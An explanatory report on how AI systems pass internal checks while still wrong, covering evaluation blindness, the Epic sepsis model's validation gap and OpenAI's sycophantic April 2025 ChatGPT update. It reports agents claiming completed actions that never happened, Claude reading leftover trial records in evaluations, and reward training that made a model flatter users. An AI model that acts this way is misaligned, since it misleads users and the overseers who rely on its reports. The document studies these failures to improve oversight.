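# When AI systems pass their checks and are still wrong: how it happens and how long it goes unnoticed

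## What an internal check is and how a wrong answer passes it

An internal check is any test, benchmark, monitor or review that the developer or operator of an artificial intelligence (AI) system uses to decide whether its outputs are acceptable. Organisations run these checks before release and while people use the system. For example, a company may score a new chatbot on questions with known answers, and a hospital may compare the predictions of its risk software with what later happened to the patients. A false pass is a wrong or misleading output, or a faulty system, that an internal check accepts. A wrong output can mislead people who rely on it even if there was no intent to mislead them.

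In "Why AI Systems Fail Quietly", published in IEEE Spectrum in 2026, Varun Raj raised the worry that AI systems can pass their checks while misleading people. A popular article soon followed, *AI systems can fail completely without crashing* (Edwards, 2026), which said that systems can pass internal checks and still produce misleading or wrong outputs, so that problems go unnoticed "for long periods of time". Edwards credited IEEE with the research but gave no incident or duration, so the article is evidence mainly that the claim had spread. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) reports that panellists in a webinar for software engineers were also raising silent failures by October. Testing the claim requires dated incidents and some account of what the checks measured.

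### What operators check, and when

An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which a developer runs to measure a model or product. A benchmark is an evaluation that many developers share so they can compare scores. For computer code, the scoring rule is usually a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run one piece of software on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model problem reports from real Python projects. A repair counts as correct if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

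Free text needs a different grader, either a person or another language model (a system that produces text) with written marking instructions. Engineers call such a model an AI judge. AI judges are much cheaper than experts and can grade answers that no one anticipated, but Anthropic advises developers to compare a judge's marks closely with those of human experts.

Operators have two further checks at release. In a canary release, they send a new version to a small share of users or servers, watch for trouble, and extend it to everyone only if none appears. In an A/B test, they split users between two versions and compare what the users do, such as whether they finish a task or come back the next day. Anthropic's guide notes that A/B tests take days or weeks to give a clear result and show little about why a metric changed.

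After release, operators monitor the system by measuring it continuously in production, where its outputs have consequences for real users. Monitoring is weak because operators rarely have the right answer to compare an output with. Much of it also comes from ordinary software, where operators track error rates, response times and whether the service is up. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) points out that these metrics all measure whether a response arrived, not whether it was any good.

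Human review can happen at any stage. Staff may read a sample of conversations, or an editor may read every line of a document before publication. People catch subtle faults that automated checks miss, but they are slow, they tire, and two reviewers may disagree. Complaints and thumbs-down clicks from users also help, although Anthropic warns that they are sparse, tend to concern severe problems and seldom come with an explanation.

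### How a false pass arises

Most checks measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what people care about. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent (a language model that works through many steps and uses tools such as databases) may report at the end that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. A check that reads this report measures a proxy, while one that queries the database comes much closer to what the traveller wants.

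Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how badly this proxy can mislead. The study used 9,876 recorded runs of customer-service agents on a benchmark that compares the final state of a simulated database with the state the task required. The agent failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those its closing message still claimed a completed action. Advani then had five language models judge whether agents had finished their tasks, using five different sets of instructions. No combination scored above 0.65 on AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing would score 0.5. The scores stayed at or below 0.65 even when the judges had the full task specification.

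Confident closing language misled the judges, raising their completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of what had happened in the database. A simple statistical classifier trained on the words of the same transcripts scored 0.83 on tasks not in its training data. The text therefore contained a usable signal, but the judges misinterpreted it. The five judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better.

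A check can also run on different data, or a different version of the software, from what people use. Anthropic asks developers to test roughly the same agent that they run in production, and admits that in some of its own internal evaluations Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left over from earlier trials. Data can also change after release. The University of Pennsylvania Health System reminds doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with cancer patients, using an algorithm that estimates the patients' risk of death. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, a routine check found that the algorithm's performance had worsened in use, which a good score before release could not have ruled out.

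Noise is another cause, and probably a common one. Language models give different answers to the same question on different runs. Suppose a product is right 90% of the time and its developer tests each version on 100 questions. The score then has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and a new version that is truly 3 points worse will score at least as well as the old one roughly a quarter of the time. With 10,000 questions, the standard error shrinks to 0.3 points and the decline is easy to detect. A single trial is even less reliable than a 100-question test. An agent that fails a quarter of its attempts has a 75% chance of passing one trial and, by Anthropic's calculation, a 42% chance of passing three in a row.

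Sometimes the check shares the system's mistaken assumption. Bajaj gives the example of Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, which was conventional software and not AI in the current sense. Auditors treated its figures as the truth, so an audit could only confirm them. Shortfalls that existed only in Horizon's records led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. The same thing happens on a small scale when a programmer writes both the code and its tests. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes code that looked for files in the wrong place and tests that put their files in that same place.

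Finally, a check may run without testing anything. In the AI assistant that Wu studied, 67 checks executed an empty piece of code for months, so they reported no faults.

### Ten thousand answers

Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, 9,000 right and 1,000 wrong, and its check passes 98% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The check accepts 8,820 right answers and 400 wrong ones, so 4.3% of the 9,220 answers that reach users are wrong.

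In general, let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers that pass, and *f* the share of wrong answers that pass. The share of wrong answers among those that pass is then

(1 − *a*)*f* / [*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*].

The formula depends on *f*, which an operator can learn only by using another method to find out which answers are wrong. The operator cannot work it out from the pass rate, which is 92.2% here.

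A second check of the same quality would pass 40% of the remaining 400 wrong answers, or 160, if its mistakes were independent of the first's, and all 400 if it had the same blind spot. Real pairs of checks mostly fall somewhere in between, and an operator can't tell much about where from the number of checks. Anthropic's guide compares layers of checking to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a failure that slips through a hole in one slice is stopped by the next as long as the holes do not line up. Advani's judges came from several companies but relied on the same confident phrases, which suggests that adding more of them would help less than if their mistakes were independent.

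An agent that fails seems less likely to claim success when someone else can independently check the result. In Advani's airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could act on the database, false claims of success made up 45% and 47% of failures. In the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could also verify the result, the share was 3%. Advani cautions that one such setting cannot show that independent verification caused the difference, since the telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

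Now suppose the system gets worse and a further 1,000 answers go wrong. If the new errors are like the old ones, the check passes 40% of them and the pass rate falls from 92.2% to 86.4%, which gives an operator watching it a reason to look. If the check cannot tell the new errors from right answers, it passes 98% of them and still accepts exactly 9,220 answers. The number of wrong answers among those accepted rises from 400 to 1,380, or 15% of them, while the pass rate the operator sees stays at 92.2%.

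### Evaluation blindness and gray failure

Bajaj, an independent researcher, calls this condition evaluation blindness. The system is failing, but every measurement in use gives values that it would also give if the system were working. Let *s* be the state of the system, *M* a measurement such as an error rate or a benchmark score, and *D* the distribution of values that *M* takes when nothing is wrong. A failing state *s* is evaluation-blind with respect to *M* if *M*(*s*) ≈ *D*, up to some tolerance, and no auxiliary signal shows the difference.

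Bajaj defines a detectability function δ for a set of checks 𝓜 = {*M*₁, …, *M*ₙ}. It equals 1 if at least one check gives a value outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise. A failure is evaluation-blind when δ(*s*, 𝓜) = 0.

Her most useful addition is a larger set, 𝓜∗, of every measurement that someone could build from the signals the system gives off. If δ(*s*, 𝓜∗) = 0, the blindness is structural, because no available signal could reveal the error, so the operator needs a new source of information, such as the judgement of human experts. If δ(*s*, 𝓜) = 0 but δ(*s*, 𝓜∗) = 1, the blindness is incidental, because a known monitor would have caught the error but nobody had installed it. One of her examples is a personal-data filter that an operator never configured.

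The line between structural and incidental blindness is less firm than the notation makes it look. Bajaj's main structural case is a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. By her account, the code used an average over a whole passage where it should have used a separate ratio for every token (a word or piece of a word). Training curves looked healthy, and a contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification. But Bajaj also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect it. A developer could have run that audit during training, which would make the blindness incidental if the audit counts as an available check.

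Her evidence needs more caution than her definition, which doesn't depend on it. She supports the idea with a sample of public incidents, and two entries in her reference list give the preprint numbers of Wu's and Advani's papers but with different titles and authors.

It also resembles an older idea that Bajaj does not cite. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) drew on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and found that most began with a component working badly while the fault-detection software reported it as healthy, rather than with a clean crash. They define gray failure as a mismatch in which at least one application using the service observes a fault that the service's own observer does not.

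| | The service works for its users | The service fails at least one user |
|---|---|---|
| **The observer reports it healthy** | Normal operation, or a fault too small to matter yet | Gray failure |
| **The observer reports a fault** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Open failure, which operators soon repair |

In one of their cases, a virtual machine (a rented computer that exists as software) lost its network connection because of a bug. The fault detector used a regular "heartbeat" signal as a proxy for the machine's health, but the signal travelled by an internal route and so didn't test the external connection. The heartbeat kept arriving, the detector kept reporting a healthy machine, and no recovery began until a customer complained.

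Huang and colleagues also distinguish gray failures that occur because every component has only a partial view from those that occur because the observer works poorly. This distinction is similar to Bajaj's but not the same, because pooling observations from many machines can expose a failure that no single machine could detect, while no amount of pooling would remove structural blindness in her sense.

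The two papers differ on how long an error goes unnoticed. Bajaj reasons that with a fixed set of checks the time to detection is infinite, and that the error comes to light only when someone adds a check, a person reads the outputs, or harm turns up elsewhere. Huang and colleagues describe faults that grow. A program that slowly uses up memory first does no visible harm, then slows its users down, and finally crashes the system, at which point even a crude detector fires. Bajaj's conclusion therefore holds for faults that don't grow, such as a language model that gives wrong answers at a steady rate and a normal speed.

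Gray failure in cloud systems by definition includes a user who can tell that something is wrong, because a page will not load or a file will not open. Someone who receives a fluent, false answer from an AI system may have no such sign. The operator and the user then both believe the system is working, and the case falls in the top left cell of the table, where it looks like normal operation.

### Four dates

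How long an error lasted depends on where one starts and stops the clock. Wu argues that every incident report should record how long the failure was silent and who finally noticed it. Four dates make that possible:

- The fault begins when the faulty version, setting or data first affects outputs in production.
- The first outside report is the earliest dated complaint or finding from someone who does not work for the operator.
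- The operator recognises the fault when it accepts that something is wrong with the system, by its own account or by an action such as withdrawing a version.
- The repair is complete when the fault no longer affects anyone's outputs.

The silent period runs from the start of the fault to the operator's recognition of it. The time from recognition to complete repair is measured separately because slow detection and slow repair are different weaknesses. The outside report matters because it can come well before recognition, in which case the operator had evidence available but had not yet acted on it.

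Published figures often fail to distinguish these dates. Bajaj, for example, says a March 2023 change in the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 168 hours to detect. That interval ends with developers' posts on a forum, so it measures the time to the first outside report. It doesn't show when OpenAI itself recognised the change.

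## The Epic sepsis alert in American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of the people who die in American hospitals have it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, have many other causes, and no single test can confirm the diagnosis.

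Hospitals have long used automatic alerts to detect sepsis. Many older ones relied on the SIRS criteria, a short list of signs of inflammation that includes temperature, heart rate and breathing rate. Aquino (2019) reports that such an alert at Saint Louis University Hospital went off for nearly everyone who came in, and staff grew tired of it. In early 2019 the hospital began using the Epic Sepsis Model instead. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells electronic record software that serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Hundreds of hospitals turned on the model.

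### What the model computes and what staff see

Epic developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports. The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results to get a number *z*, and converts *z* into a probability with the formula

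1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Staff see the result as a score from 0 to 100. The inputs include the patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medicines. The medicines later proved very important, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect sepsis.

In Saint Louis, the software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. A score of 6 or more in the emergency department, or 8 or more on a ward, triggered a pop-up alert. The doctor could open a standard set of sepsis orders, or reply that the symptoms didn't fit, that the patient needed further assessment, or that treatment was already under way. Staff responded to 50% to 60% of alerts within half an hour.

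The hospital chose its threshold using performance figures from Epic, which included the company's estimate that only 16% of alerts would be right at a threshold of 4. In 2019, when the alert had been live for months, T. Scott Isbell, who directed clinical chemistry there, told a conference that staff were still collecting data to see how it compared with the prediction.

### How AUROC measures a risk score

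Epic's information sheet put the model's AUROC at 0.76 to 0.83. This is the measure that Advani applied to AI judges. Here it is the chance that a random patient with the condition has a higher score than a random patient without it. If *S*₁ is the first patient's score and *S*₀ the second's, then

AUROC = P(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ P(*S*₁ = *S*₀).

A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The Epic model scores each patient dozens or hundreds of times during a hospital stay, so researchers have to reduce those scores to one. They usually take the highest score before a cut-off time, such as when the patient first meets the criteria for sepsis. Much of the later disagreement about the model is over when that cut-off should be.

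AUROC has the advantage of not depending on the alert threshold or on how common the condition is. For the same reason, a hospital can't use AUROC to work out how many alerts will be right, and needs counts of patients instead.

### The Michigan validation

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital used the model, published an external validation of it in JAMA Internal Medicine. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one failing organ within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 of the stays (about 7%) involved sepsis.

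The researchers obtained an AUROC of 0.63 using scores from before the onset of sepsis. This means that in 100 random pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would give the patient with sepsis the higher score in about 63. Epic's figures implied 76 to 83. The researchers also counted the alerts at a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
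|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **All stays** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 843 of the 6,971 alerts, or 12%, were right, so doctors would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An alert still raised the probability of sepsis from about 7% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it to about 5%.

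Many of the 843 patients would have gained nothing from the alert, because doctors gave them antibiotics on time anyway. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late. An early warning is supposed to help these patients, and there was one such patient for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

### How doctors' decisions entered the figures

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh said that Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

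Billing codes are a poor proxy for sepsis, partly because hospitals and departments bill differently. Testing against them also hides the model's most dangerous mistakes. If no doctor recognises a patient's sepsis and the bill never mentions it, the test counts a low score from the model as correct. Training and testing used the same definition of sepsis, so the test could not reveal flaws in that definition. Singh said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

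The model's inputs caused a separate problem that researchers call label leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the inputs. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at 10:00 a.m. and order antibiotics for a patient who first meets the formal criteria at noon. Because the model uses antibiotic orders as an input, its score rises at 10:30. A researcher who checks the scores from before noon will credit the model with a correct prediction an hour and a half ahead, although the score added nothing to what the doctor already believed.

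*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reported an early sign of the timing problem more than two years before the Michigan study. The researchers tested the model on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals. They also used diagnosis codes to decide who had sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.73, close to Epic's range. But the score reached their threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had drawn the first sample for a lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The researchers, one of whom worked for Epic, suggested that the delay might be partly due to the model not running in the emergency departments.

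### The score before treatment begins

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the leakage directly. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each stay, they found the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, and treated it as the moment a clinician had recognised possible sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, this order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then took the highest score before three different cut-offs.

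| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model therefore looked strong, weak or useless on the same patients, depending on the cut-off. Only the last row measures what a hospital wants from an early warning.

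Some of the fall occurred because fewer test results are available early in a stay, which gives any model less data. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues trained a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell between the last two cut-offs, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that the model relied on doctors' decisions and was not just short of data.

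Taking the highest score in a stay may also have made the model look worse than it was. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) points out that longer stays tend to have higher maximum scores by chance, because they contain more scores. In the Michigan data, patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, that is about 15 scores against about 260. The AUROC of 0.62 therefore probably understates how well the model ranks patients at the same point in their stays, and the 0.47 may too. This objection doesn't apply to the alert counts. Before the first order, the model still flagged only a fifth of the sepsis cases, and 95% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

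In Bajaj's terms, this was incidental blindness. Hospital records already included the time of every order, so anyone with access to them could have run the test years earlier.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 results, telling Jercich (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to examine many patients. Epic said that attending doctors and nurses would use a higher one, and that every hospital should tune the model before turning it on. It also argued that the model was meant to find patients whose sepsis was hard to recognise, and that it would probably have identified 183 patients in Michigan who might otherwise have been missed.

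The point about thresholds is partly right, because a higher threshold would have removed some of the 6,128 false alerts. But it could not have reduced the 1,709 missed cases and would probably have added to them. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the AUROC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

In Epic's statement that month, *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021), two of the company's clinicians said that the model identified more patients correctly, and with fewer alerts, than the SIRS alerts it was meant to improve on. That is plausible, because a model can fall well short of its advertised accuracy and still be better than the one before it. In Colorado, the Epic model had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing early warning score.

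The statement also described a "validation utility" that let each health system test the model on its own patients. The tool is useful only if its definition of sepsis is sound. A hospital that used its own billing codes to identify sepsis and included scores from the whole stay could have repeated Epic's mistake and taken the result as confirmation that the model worked.

Epic's best argument is about patient outcomes. It said that sepsis mortality had improved at two health systems, Prisma and North Oaks, and in September 2021 it cited an independent study in which the alert led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes (Epic, 2021). When the 2024 study appeared, a spokesperson again pointed to published benefits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. But Kamran and colleagues cite other research that found no improvement in the time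 to antibiotics. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because hospitals usually introduce an alert together with new routines for nurses, doctors and pharmacists. Those routines could save lives even if the score ranks patients poorly, so evidence that the whole programme works does not show that the score is accurate.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company described the change as an ordinary improvement. Epic switched from logistic regression to gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can now train the model on their own records. Epic also replaced its definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, an international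 standard that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function.

The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems while the old version ran silently. Depending on the health system, the new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before a clinician's first relevant order. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's and outside figures roughly agreed.

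False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms. Wong and colleagues also had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable.

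Some of the difference between the AUROC of 0.63 from 2021 and the newer 0.92 may come from the patients studied rather than a better model. The newer studies include people who visited an emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues, who ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, found an AUROC of 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The new version still outperformed the old one when Wong and colleagues compared the two on the same patients.

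Dutta and colleagues also showed how much the model's measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis. With the same scores and patients, the AUROC was 0.85 under a CDC definition, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.94 under a definition adapted from the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals. Using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the Sepsis-3 figure to 0.75, although a similar restriction for blood cultures and antibiotics made no difference.

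The Sepsis-3 definition may place the onset of sepsis later than the point when clinicians would start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions drawn from eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. A model could therefore alert several hours before that onset and still be later than a careful doctor would have acted. Wong and colleagues partly answer this concern with their finding that the new version's correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order a clinician actually placed.

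### Accuracy at other hospitals

Epic's sepsis model also fell short outside Michigan. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, by researchers at Northwell Health in New York. They found 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic's models for hospital readmission and end-of-life care also performed below their reported ranges. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, which is correct but does not justify the figures it originally reported.

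Results also varied widely around the average. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. Some of the variation comes from different cut-offs and definitions, and some from the patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

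Epic's model is not the only one to lose accuracy at a new site. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy*, Berlin researchers trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV, a public set of American intensive-care records. Its AUROC was 0.84 on American patients held out for testing, but 0.67 on 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin, with no retraining. Differences in patients and treatment probably explain part of the drop. The definition of sepsis may also have contributed, because the Berlin records lacked laboratory cultures and the researchers had to infer a suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

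Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, is a counterexample because it appears to have kept its accuracy at another organisation. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency department sites of Summa Health. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at every site. The result needs some caution because some of the researchers had helped put Sepsis Watch into use at Duke, and because emergency departments see many patients who are easy to rank as low risk.

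### Four years without independent figures

The first version was in use by 1 June 2017, when the Colorado data begin. Aquino also dates its launch to 2017, while Wong and colleagues say it was released in 2018. Bennett and colleagues published their figures in February 2019, about 20 months after the Colorado data begin, but one of them was an Epic employee. The Michigan researchers wrote in June 2021 that nobody had yet published an independent validation (quoted in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*). Hospitals had therefore used the model for about four years, or three if it was released in 2018, before independent figures appeared.

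The end of the silent period is harder to date, because Epic developed the model and hundreds of separate hospitals operated it. In its public replies, Epic did not accept that the first version was faulty, so each hospital had to decide for itself. Many did not reach a conclusion, or kept the model anyway. Harris Health in Houston turned on the first version in December 2022, 18 months after the Michigan study and four months after Epic released a replacement.

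*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the alert in two Harris Health emergency departments. Over 145,885 encounters in 2023, the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within its six-hour window, and 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis in that time. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of the model.

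The problem lasted for several reasons. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. The Pew Charitable Trusts add that nobody has to file a central report when faulty AI deprives a patient of appropriate care. Missed cases are also hard to trace to the model, because doctors miss sepsis without software too. A nurse who sees a patient deteriorate without an alert has no reason to suspect the model in particular. Only a count over thousands of hospital stays could show that the model was missing two cases in three.

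### Health-care cost as a proxy for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a different medical risk score, which American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a proxy for how ill the patient would be. Cost was the wrong target because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, in part due to Black patients having less access to care. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. Checking the score against costs, its developer's measure of accuracy, could not expose this problem, because the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients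 among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

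## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI relied on user approval, another misleading proxy, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a single-minded pursuit of human approval. A sycophantic model may agree with a false claim, praise a weak business plan, or tell someone who treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong.

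### The four checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes in unusual detail how the company tests an update before release.

| Check | What it measured | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline evaluations** | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| **Safety evaluations** | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No reported failure |
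| **Expert spot checks** | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it at length | Some testers said it felt "slightly" off |
| **Small A/B tests** | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

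### How the training changed

OpenAI first trains a chat model to imitate good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In the simplest case, the total reward for an answer *y* is a weighted sum,

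*R*(*y*) = *w*₁*r*₁(*y*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*y*) + …,

where *r*ᵢ is the score from one signal and *w*ᵢ is its weight.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company has not disclosed the weights of the two signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. If both have a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05.

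The update also combined several changes, including to memory and the freshness of the data, that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. If a frank answer scores 0.10 higher than a flattering one and three changes each cut that lead by 0.04, the frank answer still leads after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.02 after all three. OpenAI's early assessment was that the real changes may have added up in this way.

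A thumbs-up is a particularly risky reward because it comes from the person the answer flatters. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning tends to exploit whichever reward is easiest to increase, and suspects that this was the thumbs signal.

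### Why the update passed

None of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy, so a model could score well offline and still be sycophantic. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made this research part of the release process. The safety evaluations mostly covered attempts to misuse the model, but a sycophantic answer can harm someone who asked an innocent question.

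The A/B test had a more basic flaw, because it measured much the same thing that the new signal rewarded. Training a model to get more thumbs-up clicks should raise its approval rating whether its answers become more useful or just more flattering. Epic's test of its sepsis model had a similar weakness, since it used the same definition of sepsis that Epic had used to train the model. Counting daily returns doesn't solve the problem, because people may come back because the chatbot helps them or because they enjoy the praise.

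Experimental evidence suggests that approval can mislead in this way. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study in *Science* that included an experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were surer that they had been right in a personal conflict and less willing to apologise. In one exploratory measure, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, against 75% in the comparison group. Yet the participants who talked to the sycophantic AI trusted it more and wanted to use it again.

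But users don't always want more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made economic decisions, some with an ordinary chatbot and some with one told to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot already favoured whatever the user was inclined to do, so the experiment suggests that approval levels off or falls beyond a certain amount of flattery, but doesn't show that users prefer a frank model. The subject may also matter, since people probably want reassurance more when describing a quarrel than when dividing up an investment.

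The spot checks did produce a warning, though OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a stronger warning. They say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack messaging channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts say OpenAI released the update because the measurements looked good.

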